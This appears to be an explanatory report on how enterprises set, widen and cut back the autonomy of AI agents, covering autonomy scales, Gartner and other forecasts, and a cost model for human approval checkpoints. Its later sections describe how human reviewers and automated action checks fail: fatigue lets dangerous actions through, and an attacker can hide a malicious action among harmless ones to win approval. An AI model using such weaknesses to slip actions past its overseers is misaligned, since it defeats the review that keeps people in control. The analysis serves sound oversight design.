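# How enterprises set and adjust the autonomy of AI agents: forecasts, evidence and tests

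## What it means to set an AI agent's autonomy level

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and can use tools to run code, send messages, change records or pay out money. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and close IT tickets. Each company must decide how much an agent may do before a person gets involved, and that setting is the agent's autonomy level. Forecasts of where companies will set it differ widely. In some, companies keep agents within fixed limits and people approve the important steps. In others, companies widen agents' permissions in stages as the agents build a record of good work. In the boldest forecasts, human review disappears altogether.

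The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists what most definitions share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a broader definition that includes any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security frameworks, complains in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) that the label covers both a chatbot that suggests replies for a person to check and a system that changes live code without approval. A firm that reports "using agents" could therefore be running either kind of system.

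### Capability, access and permission

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund claims. Its capability is how well it reads a complaint, finds the order and applies the returns policy. Its access is the set of systems the shop has connected it to, which might be only the order records or might include the payment system. Its permission is what it may do with that access before a staff member has to act. The autonomy level measures only permission, so a mediocre agent may run unattended because it can only look things up, while staff may have to approve every payment a very capable agent makes.

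Writers use different terms for what an agent can do, as distinct from how independently it does it. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions that an agent's tools and access rights allow. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which a short list of tools restricts. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. IMDA draws the same distinction with two versions of a software engineering agent. One can read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but cannot write to anything. The other can browse the web and modify files, with a person approving each step.

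Reversibility should be grouped with access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, determined by how the tool works and what a rollback costs, whereas the need for approval is part of the oversight design. For example, whether the shop can recover a mistaken refund depends on the payment system, not on whether a manager approved it.

Permission, unlike capability, also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a robot that can work unattended in a warehouse. If it were moved to a care home, it would have the same abilities but would not automatically be allowed to work unattended.

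### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their scale varies only the user's role and holds the model, tools and environment constant. IMDA and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapt this scale, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it in full to sort a company's agents by risk.

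The refund agent can illustrate each level of the scale once it has a spending limit and an escalation rule. For the limit, the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a sample rule that lets an account named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. That rule only permits or blocks refunds, so the shop has to add an escalation rule for a $900 claim to reach a person. Under the escalation rule, the agent stops and passes the case to a supervisor if the claim is for $500 or more or shows any sign of fraud.

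At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and makes the decisions, while the agent helps when asked. The agent may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves. In the shop, a service representative opens the claim, has the agent pull up the order and summarise the policy, and issues the refund. The representative stays in control throughout, so never has to take over from the agent.

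A *collaborator* (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan for the morning's forty claims, and the representative edits it, keeps the claims from difficult customers and gives the agent the rest. The representative can take over any claim at any time, even one the agent has half finished.

At level 3 the agent leads and the person becomes a *consultant*. The agent works through each claim and asks the representative when it needs judgement, such as whether a scratched table counts as damaged or whether this customer would prefer store credit. The representative can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over the claim or edit the result directly.

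Level 4 makes the person an *approver*. The agent involves the person only when it meets a problem it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a failure that halts the work, or when a consequential action needs sign-off. The limit and the escalation rule now mostly determine what the agent can do alone. A $120 refund goes out at once, but a $900 refund waits at a human checkpoint, where the agent's work stops until somebody approves it. A level 3 agent would ask the person what to do about the claim, whereas a level 4 agent chooses an action and asks the person to approve or reject it. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will start to approve without looking.

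An *observer*, at level 5, reads the logs and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch that stops all of the agent's activity. The agent pays or refuses the $900 refund, and the staff can find out which afterwards. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as an agent in a sealed test environment or material so complex that a person's involvement would add errors.

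Feng and colleagues' scale defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which at a refund desk is the customer. A customer who confirms "yes, refund my card" is an involved user by that definition but doesn't safeguard the shop. The user may also be another AI system, so an agent with an "approver" may have no human involved. For a company's purposes, the relevant person is someone acting for the company.

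Measuring the level is also difficult. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which first runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it rates as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. This measures the least user involvement the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to permission. A refund agent that passed unaided would rate as level 5 even in a shop where staff approve every payment.

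### The older scales

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. The line starts with Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, which gave the field a ten-level scale. A later version appears in FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard. From the bottom up, the system:

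1. offers no assistance
2. offers a complete set of alternatives
3. narrows them to a few
4. suggests one
5. acts if the user approves
6. gives the user a limited time to veto, then acts
7. acts, then informs the user
8. acts, and informs the user on request
9. acts, and informs the user if the system judges it necessary
10. acts with no human intervention

In the first five steps, nothing happens without a person, and the top four differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The veto step has no counterpart among the five user roles. For example, a shop could hold each refund for two hours and release it unless a supervisor objects. This arrangement would be hard to classify in a survey that offers only "human approves" and "human monitors", because the supervisor can stop a refund but doesn't have to approve it.

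The FAA standard also advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is the fourth of the scale's ten steps.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a system's work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The refund agent may gather order records and compare them with the policy unaided, recommend a decision, and still need a person to release the money. A single scale gives the whole system one level, so it would be equally fair to rate this agent "highly autonomous" or "barely autonomous".

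### Allowed autonomy

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each system two grades. The *autonomous capability level*, C1 to C5, records what the system can technically do. The *allowed autonomy level*, A1 to A5, records what the organisation authorises it to do, and should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

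| Allowed level | Human role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Instructions on | Analyse and recommend; people carry out everything |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints; nobody approves single steps |
| A5 | Mind off | Run operations within policies that people authorised beforehand |

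Reviewers first grade a system's capability. This grade sets the highest autonomy level allowed, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether the actions can be reversed and who would be accountable for a failure. If the risk is too high, they lower the allowed level. If it is too high even at A1, they send the system back for redesign.

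Zheng and colleagues describe two of the company's systems, both running one level below their caps. One finds gaps in drilling sensor data, works out the cause and launches repair jobs. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The company can move the data system from A2 to A3 as confidence grows, or back again, without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit between A1 and A3. Their evidence is the company's account of its own practice, and they leave a wider evaluation of the scheme to future work.

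The cap is open to question. Feng and colleagues hold that a weak agent can safely run alone on a simple, well-scoped task, and Zheng and colleagues say much the same in their text, but their table would confine a C1 system to A1 however harmless its job. A3 is also broader than it looks, because it requires only that an action have human approval, be reversible, or come with some other mitigation. One refund agent at A3 might wait for a person to approve every payment, while another pays on its own because the finance team can reverse the transfer. The A3 label therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a human checkpoint.

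Grades do not translate from one scheme to another either. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent executes consequential actions on its own within bounded authority, and an A4 agent can also delegate some of that authority to other agents. Reavis has six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At Level 3, the agent decides alone within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000. Even the same role name can refer to the person in one scheme and the AI in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI.

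### Who sets the level, and what it attaches to

When a company uses an AI agent, several parties influence its autonomy level, although Feng and colleagues write as though the agent's developer chooses it. Vendors set the defaults, which can be loose. IMDA describes the default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, as permissive, and tells companies to tighten them. Administrators can then impose limits from outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a product that lets security, compliance and operations teams write rules about which tools an agent may use, without changing the agent's code. A gateway checks every request against the rules before letting it through. IMDA prefers such controls to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass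 or lose track of.

Teams also set autonomy separately for different types of task. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, told IMDA how it did this for its own IT helpdesk agent. The company scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of tickets, the agent proposes a fix and the colleague who filed the ticket confirms it, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Individual users may also set limits. In Feng and colleagues' sketch of a level 4 agent, before the task begins, the user lists the actions that need approval.

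Reavis proposes that more autonomous agents should need approval from more senior people. A business owner could approve an agent that asks before every action, but an executive would have to sign off on one that people only monitor. He estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations that deploy agents have no formal classification and decide case by case.

An autonomy level can apply to anything from a single action to all of a firm's agents. The AWS rule governs one action, the refund. Dayos sets levels by kind of task, so its one agent has three levels at once. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would apply to a whole agent. An outside body would certify the highest level at which the agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment, and a new tool could invalidate the certificate. A firm can also set a maximum level for every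 agent it runs. Asking a company like Dayos how much autonomy its agents have is therefore not very informative, because the answer could be none, some or a lot, depending on the task.

### Bounded, staged and full

The refund agent example shows why bounded, staged and full autonomy are not low, middle and high levels on a single scale, although forecasts usually present them that way.

*Bounded autonomy* means that an agent acts alone only within stated limits on tasks, data, money or reversibility. The refund agent, with its $500 limit and escalation rule, is an example. *Full autonomy* means that the agent pursues its goal with no human approval or review required. An agent can have both at once, because a limit on what it can do doesn't have to involve a person. Suppose the shop deleted the escalation rule and had the agent reject every claim of $500 or more. The agent would be fully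 autonomous because no employee would approve or review its decisions, but it would still be bounded because it could not pay out $500 or more.

Bounds can also be looser than they sound. If the only limit is on the size of each refund, an agent could issue a thousand refunds of $499, or $499,000 in total, without asking anyone. Full autonomy requires more than not needing approval. The Dayos agent closes most tickets without an engineer, but it isn't fully autonomous, because a reviewer audits a sample of those tickets every two weeks.

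Under *staged autonomy*, an agent's permissions widen or narrow in steps, each tied to evidence of performance. Suppose the shop starts in January with staff approving every refund. In April, after three months in which staff overturned almost none of the agent's proposals, the shop lets it pay refunds below $50 without approval, and in July it raises the limit to $500. In October a series of fraudulent claims gets through, and the shop lowers the limit to $50 again. Reavis suggests that such reductions could be automatic when monitoring detects an anomaly. The agent is bounded at every point from April onwards, and its autonomy is staged because the shop adjusts its permissions over the year in response to evidence. The shop could also have kept the $500 limit permanently or eventually stopped requiring staff approval for any refund.

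A firm can keep its agents bounded while widening their autonomy in stages, so forecasts of both can come true at the same firm in the same year. For example, a survey taken in July might find an agent with a $500 spending limit and a human checkpoint, but it would not show whether the limit had been $500 from the start or had been $50 in June.

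## What forecasters expect enterprises to do

Most forecasts about how much autonomy companies will give AI agents come from firms that sell research, consulting or software. Some forecasters expect human checkpoints to last, others expect companies to keep widening what agents may do alone, and the rest expect companies to widen it too fast and then pull back. All three forecasts could prove true of a single company in the same year.

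### Gartner's open forecasts

Gartner sells research subscriptions, consulting and conferences to technology executives and to the vendors that supply them. Four of its open forecasts directly concern autonomy. It published two in June 2025, on cancelled projects and work decisions (Gartner, 2025). It published a third in April 2026, on assistive AI (Gartner, 2026), and a fourth in May 2026, on demotions (Gartner, 2026).

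| Published | What Gartner expects | Share of what | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Companies cancel more than 40% | Agentic AI projects | End of 2027 |
| June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% autonomously, up from 0% in 2024 | Day-to-day work decisions | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Over half stop paying for assistive AI | Enterprises | 2028 |
| May 2026 | 40% demote or decommission autonomous agents | Enterprises | 2027 |

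Gartner attributes the cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma described most agentic projects at the time as early experiments, driven by hype and often misapplied. She also thought that models were too immature to pursue complex business goals alone. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did, while many others had relabelled chatbots and older automation. It supplied data from one survey, a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The poll covers spending and gives no basis for estimating how many projects will fail.

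Gartner offers less reasoning for the 15% forecast. It expects agents to automate complex tasks that scripted bots and virtual assistants can't handle, but it doesn't explain why the share should reach 15% specifically.

In its April 2026 forecast of what companies will buy, Gartner expects most enterprises to switch from assistive AI (copilots and advisers that help a person do the work) to platforms that commit to a result. Agents on these platforms would have "delegated authority" to trigger actions across the company's systems. Gartner expects the change to come first in time-sensitive work with many approvals, where waiting for a decision does the most harm. People would become "agent stewards", who supervise outcomes instead of performing tasks. The agents would still have to stay within company policy, so the forecast is for wider but still bounded autonomy.

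Of the four forecasts, only the one about demotions explicitly involves companies reducing an agent's autonomy. Gartner sorts agents into four levels. An "observe" agent only reads data, and an "advise" agent drafts or recommends while people carry out the actions. A third-level agent acts only after a person approves each action. A top-level agent acts alone within guardrails, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results. Gartner doesn't define a demotion, but moving a refund agent from the top level back to needing approval for every payment would presumably count.

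Gartner blames the demotions it predicts on companies that either lock agents down or trust them fully. If a company applies the same controls to every agent, it holds back the simple ones, and employees start building their own without permission. It also leaves the more autonomous ones with too little supervision. Gartner expects companies to find these gaps only after something has gone wrong in live use. The forecast's "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

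### The case for lasting checkpoints

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil make the most careful argument for this position. They expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3, where agents carry out single tasks on request, advise, or act under supervision, and companies to assign A4 and A5 more selectively. At A4, nobody approves the individual steps, some of which may be irreversible, so safety depends on how well people chose the goals and limits beforehand. They compare an agent to an employee who is fully capable of a task but still needs approval to do it.

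That comparison suggests the best argument for keeping checkpoints as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are no easier to undo, and the company is still responsible for the result. If an error would be serious enough, a company may want a person to approve an agent's actions even when the agent is almost always right.

Insurance could strengthen this incentive. *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions* (Gibson, 2026) reports a forecast that insurers, rather than regulators, will drive AI governance by 2030, because companies will have to meet strict underwriting standards to reduce the cost of liability cover. If insurers required a person to approve large payments, companies would have a reason to keep that step however good the agent became. But the same forecast describes companies building controls directly into their AI systems, and insurers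 might accept those controls instead of a person's approval.

Other forecasters in this group make less precise claims. In *Predictions 2026*, the research firm Forrester puts a system that could manage an entire business unit without human involvement "a few years away". Companies could remove many checkpoints without reaching that level of autonomy. Invisible Technologies' *Trends in agentic AI for 2026* predicts a need for "human intelligence in the loop for another decade". Invisible supplies human experts to train and evaluate AI systems, so it has a direct interest in that being true. Gartner (2026) also expects people to remain central to running and governing automated businesses, partly because customers will want to deal with people when the stakes are high. But people can govern a business without approving each of its agents' actions.

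ExxonMobil uses agents in its own operations, so its expectation is less of a sales pitch, although the staff who wrote it are also defending their own framework. They set no date. The expectation could hold even if agents did a great deal of work without review, because A3 includes agents that take reversible actions without approval.

Arguments based on what models can't yet do are weaker than arguments based on reversibility and liability, because forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey on how well the best model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Verma's judgement that models were too immature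 dates from June 2025, several months before the survey.

### The case for steady widening

This section includes Gartner's forecasts about work decisions and assistive AI, and one from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents that run on them. Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common. Such agents could still remain a small minority, so this forecast is compatible with the view that most applications will stay at the lower levels.

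The best argument for widening an agent's autonomy is that approval takes time. Suppose an agent prepares a purchase order in twenty seconds and a manager approves it four hours later. A faster agent would save at most twenty seconds, but removing the approval for small orders would eliminate almost all of the delay on those orders.

Gartner (2026) predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. If each agent asked for one approval a day and each approval took a minute, the company would need 2,500 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. The actual workload could be much smaller, since many of those agents may only look things up or summarise documents. But a company that wanted a person to approve every action would have to limit its agents' work to what its staff had time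 to check.

Companies could also widen agents' autonomy steadily and still be cautious if they did it in stages. A company could remove a large share of its checkpoints by trusting an agent only with routine cases, because these usually outnumber difficult ones.

Several other forecasts seem to support this position but are really about how widely organisations will use agents:

- Gartner (2026) expects at least 80% of governments to use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government could presumably count towards that figure by automating a single kind of decision.
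- The research firm IDC expects 45% of organisations to run agents at scale across their business functions by 2030, according to IDC (2025). Those agents could all be waiting for approval.
- Gartner (2025) describes a progression in business software from assistants to agents that handle one kind of task, and then to agents that work together within an application. It expected the task-specific agents to reach up to 40% of enterprise applications by 2026, a forecast that is about to come due. Again, this concerns what the software can do and not what its users allow.

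*AI agent orchestration*, from the consultancy Deloitte, comes closer to forecasting what agents will be permitted to do. It predicts that the most advanced firms will start to move towards human monitoring in 2026, so this forecast can also be checked soon. Under human monitoring, a person watches the agent and can interrupt it but doesn't approve each action.

Even the forecast about assistive AI is only indirect evidence of how much autonomy enterprises will give agents. A company might stop paying for a copilot, buy a platform whose agents can act across all its systems, and require approval for everything they do. That company would count towards Gartner's "over half" even though it hadn't removed any checkpoints.

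### The case for expansion followed by retreat

Companies may be granting permissions faster than they learn to manage them. Gartner reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, though its press release doesn't describe the survey behind the figure. If the number of agents grows nearly as fast as Gartner expects, many companies will be running agents whose permissions nobody has properly checked.

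Some failures are also hard to find before launch. A company can test a refund agent on last year's claims, but not on a fraud that criminals invent later. A person who reads every claim might notice that something has changed, but without that person the company may not find out until the losses appear in its accounts. This is the strongest reason to expect companies to cut back their agents' autonomy, because it applies even to those that tested their agents carefully.

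Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. In this forecast, too, companies hand work to AI too early and then reverse part of the decision. But a company could rehire staff because it misjudged how much work there would be, without changing its agents' permissions.

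Cancelled projects are limited evidence that enterprises will reduce agents' autonomy. Two of Gartner's three causes, cost and unclear value, are unrelated to how much an agent may do alone. A company that drops an email-drafting agent because it is too expensive hasn't reduced any other agent's authority to act. Only cancellations caused by poor risk controls are relevant to autonomy, and Gartner doesn't estimate how many there will be.

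Demotions are better evidence, but a demotion doesn't necessarily mean the company's approach has failed. Under staged autonomy, a company should narrow an agent's permissions after bad results. The online shop that cut its refund limit from $500 to $50 after a series of fraudulent claims did the right thing, and it could raise the limit again once it had better fraud checks. Gartner's forecast covers only demotions where the company discovers a governance gap only after an incident. Researchers who asked companies only whether they had demoted an agent would count both kinds of demotion.

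Companies that restrict agents may also lose track of how employees use them. Gartner warns that employees who can't get what they need from approved tools will bypass the controls and use AI that the company doesn't know about. Official records could then show the company cutting back on agents while the amount of unreviewed work stayed the same or grew.

### How the forecasts can all come true

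Gartner's forecasts count projects, decisions and enterprises, while Zheng and colleagues refer to applications. These measures can move in opposite directions because a small number of agents can make most of a company's automated decisions.

Suppose a company starts twenty agent projects, cancels ten because they cost too much, and deploys the other ten. Eight of the deployed agents wait for a person's approval and handle 100 decisions a day each. The other two, a refund agent and an IT helpdesk agent, act alone and make 1,000 decisions a day each. Staff make another 12,000 decisions a day without any agent.

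After a series of fraudulent claims, the company requires approval for every refund. Meanwhile the helpdesk agent has done well, so the company extends it to all its offices, where it makes 3,000 decisions a day.

| | Before the fraud | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that act without approval | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unreviewed agent decisions per day | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All decisions per day, including those by staff | 14,800 | 16,800 |
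| Unreviewed share of all decisions | 13.5% | 17.9% |

The company has cancelled half its projects and reduced one agent's autonomy after an incident. Nine of its ten agents now have a human checkpoint, which supports the view that checkpoints will last. But the number of unreviewed decisions has risen by 50%, and their share of all decisions now exceeds the 15% that Gartner predicts for 2028.

The three positions conflict only in their stronger forms. The share of decisions made without review can't rise very far if checkpoints last for nearly all decisions, and not just for most agents. A general retreat from autonomy would reduce the total number of unreviewed decisions, but Gartner doesn't forecast one. It expects 40% of enterprises to demote or decommission agents, which could mean one agent each, and it also expects the number of agents and the share of autonomous decisions to grow.

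### Interests and methods

Gartner's customers include both the companies that buy agents and the vendors that sell them, so it has no obvious interest in one outcome over another, but it does have an interest in executives believing that the matter is urgent and difficult. In its release on cancelled projects, it directs clients to its report on how to avoid agentic AI failure. In its release on demotions, it recommends its own scheme of autonomy levels as the remedy and advertises conferences on the subject.

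Vendors repeat these forecasts selectively. Slack, the workplace messaging company, belongs to Salesforce, which sells AI agents. Slack's page *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* advertises a Gartner report with the forecast that agents will make at least 15% of work decisions by 2028. The page does not mention that Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic projects.

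None of the three releases containing these four forecasts explains how Gartner's analysts reached their figures, how confident they are, or what data would show whether the forecasts were right. A reader therefore can't tell whether the 40% figure came from a model, a survey or an analyst's judgement. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees run without their employer's approval, classes the forecasts on work decisions and cancelled projects as grey literature, meaning material published outside academic channels. Zheng and colleagues give reasons for their expectation but don't estimate how many applications will be at each level.

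### Probability forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Metaculus both publish their methods. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys of experts and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes "superforecasters", people who made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Anyone can enter a forecast on the Metaculus website, which shows how many people have answered each question and how much they disagree.

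Neither appears to have published a probability forecast of how much companies will let agents do without approval. The panel has covered related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 to questions about AI's long-term impact and the length of software tasks that models can complete. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on new models.

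The closest Metaculus question, *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), asks what share of these workers will hand AI a task of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030. The median answer from 20 forecasters was 84%, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 66% to 93%. But workers who delegate a long task may still check the result before using it, so 84% would be compatible with human review of everything. Another question, *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), asks what share will call their deployment "mature" in 2029. The estimate was 75.4%, from only three forecasters. A mature deployment could also have any level of autonomy.

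Metaculus also launched a tournament on AI and work in April 2026. Its 93 questions cover employment, wages, education and AI adoption, according to *Labor Automation Tournament* (christian, 2026). The examples given there include the share of US workers who will use AI every day in 2030 and 2035, but none are about approval. By December 2026, the median question had 27 active forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

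Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces the expert panel's forecast that generative AI will assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. This is roughly comparable with Gartner's forecast that agents will make 15% of work decisions alone by 2028. The two could both be right, even with AI involved in so few hours, because an agent that settles a thousand routine claims overnight adds a thousand decisions and almost no human work hours.

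## When removing a human checkpoint pays, and rules for promoting or demoting an agent

A human checkpoint prevents some harm, and it costs staff time and delay. Forecasters who expect checkpoints to last stress the harm, while those who expect companies to remove them stress the delay. A company can compare the two in money if it can estimate four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that an action is harmful
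- *h*, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches
- *L*, the loss when a harmful action goes through
- *c*, the cost of one review, including the delay

Reviewing an action pays when *p* × *h* × *L*, the average loss that one review prevents, is greater than *c*.

### What one review is worth

Suppose one in every 1,000 payments that an agent proposes is harmful, and each harmful payment loses the company $5,000. Without review, the company loses an average of $5 per payment. If a clerk's time costs $30 an hour and each review takes about a minute, review costs about 50 cents per payment. The share of the $5 loss that review prevents depends on how closely the clerk reads.

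| Share of harmful payments caught | Loss prevented per review | After the 50-cent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.50 | +$4.00 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | +$0.18 |
| 5% | $0.25 | −$0.25 |

The two lower rates come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% late in long sessions. The checkpoint in the example breaks even at a catch rate of 10%, so it could save money at one company and lose money at another that runs the same agent, depending on the catch rate.

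The formula can also help set a spending limit. If the clerk catches 90% of harmful payments, review pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than about $556, which is close to the online shop's $500 limit. If the clerk catches 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $3,700. By this formula, a company with careless reviewers should let its agent handle larger payments alone, but it would usually do better to improve the reviewing. In this example, raising the catch rate from 5% to 90% is worth $4.25 per payment, while dropping the review saves only 25 cents.

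Delay can outweigh all of this. If waiting for approval costs the company $10 per payment, even the careful clerk's review loses money.

### Adding an automated check

Many companies can put an automated action check (a second model or rule that allows or blocks each action) before the human reviewer. The reviewer then adds value only by catching what the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A check that good would cut the expected loss in the payments example from $5 to 55 cents. A clerk who caught 90% of the remaining harm would prevent just under 50 cents of loss per review, so even careful reviewing would cost slightly more than it saved. A clerk who caught 13.6% would prevent about 7 cents.

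That calculation assumes that people catch the errors the check misses as reliably as they catch others. The experiment suggests they are worse at it. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or 5%. Catching errors at that rate would be worth about 3 cents per payment. Perhaps the commands that the check misses also tend to look harmless to people. A reviewer with information that the check lacks, such as from a phone call with the supplier, might do better.

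Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, and tested it on commands in a coding tool, not on payments. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated check also blocks some good actions. If it wrongly stopped one payment in 100 and each mistake took $5 of staff time to fix, the company would spend another 5 cents per payment on average.

### Choosing which actions to review

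In the example so far, every payment carries the same risk and the clerk's catch rate stays the same all day. These simplifications are unrealistic, and they make it look as if the company must review every payment or none.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan, an independent researcher, applied this model to 125 agent actions, most chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through. These failure rates are high because the automated guard that sorted the actions was weak on hard cases. The study used no human reviewers, and, as Turan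 acknowledges, its finding that more review can reduce safety follows directly from the assumed fatigue.

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the same attack never worked.

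So removing a checkpoint from low-risk actions can make the remaining checkpoints more effective. Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a day, one of them harmful. A clerk who reads them all and catches 5% of the harmful ones prevents an average loss of $250 a day, but the review costs $500. Now suppose the clerk reads only the 100 payments that a risk score ranks as riskiest, which include the harmful one 70% of the time. With a tenth as much to read, the clerk catches half of the harmful payments in that group. Review then prevents an average loss of $1,750 a day and costs $50.

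Errors that spread from one action to the next give another reason to review only some actions. If an agent enters a wrong supplier address and nobody notices, its later payments to that supplier go wrong as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a term β for how fast errors spread through unreviewed work. Write *r* for the cost of a review and *H* for the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading. When *H* is less than *r*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

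(*r* − *H*) / (2 × β × *H*)

up to a maximum of 100%. With a review at 50 cents, harm at 15 cents and β at 1.5, the company should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest, even though the average action isn't worth checking on its own. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the company should review everything or nothing. The model is conceptual, with no data behind β, and it assumes that a reviewer catches every error.

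The cost of a human checkpoint also depends on how often work passes through it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates cost per case, adding the extra cost of a human decision each time the case reaches one. An invoice returned to the supplier twice for corrections may pass the same 50-cent checkpoint three times, so the company pays $1.50 to approve it.

### What the cost model leaves out

Very rare, very large losses can outweigh every other term in the formula. Suppose one payment in a million could cost the company $50 million. That adds $50 to the expected loss per payment, ten times the loss from ordinary errors, and a review by a clerk who caught only 5% of such cases would be worth $2.50. If the true chance were one in 100 million, the same review would be worth 2.5 cents. No company can use its own records to tell those two chances apart. The company may also not survive the loss,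 in which case an average is the wrong basis for the decision.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to run such agents, sets a permanent approval floor, under which irreversible actions that could do wide damage always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record is. This gives little protection if the person approves requests without reading them.

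Liability can justify a checkpoint that catches nothing, because an approval that an insurer or a customer's contract requires has a value separate from *h*. Jarmak warns that a reviewer who can't see the relevant evidence, or can't stop the action, takes the blame without reducing the risk. A person can also be accountable without approving each action. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, gives every AI output a named human owner, but at higher levels of autonomy the owner may do no more than confirm that the monitoring worked.

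The formula also treats every action as a separate risk, but an agent that misreads a new returns policy will misread it on every claim. If it overpays by $40 on each of 300 claims a day, the shop loses $12,000 a day. A clerk who reads 60 claims and has a one-in-eight chance of noticing the error in each will almost certainly find the problem that day, and catching it once is enough to stop the rest. Checking a sample is therefore very good value. But reading all 300 won't help if the clerk hasn't heard about the new policy either.

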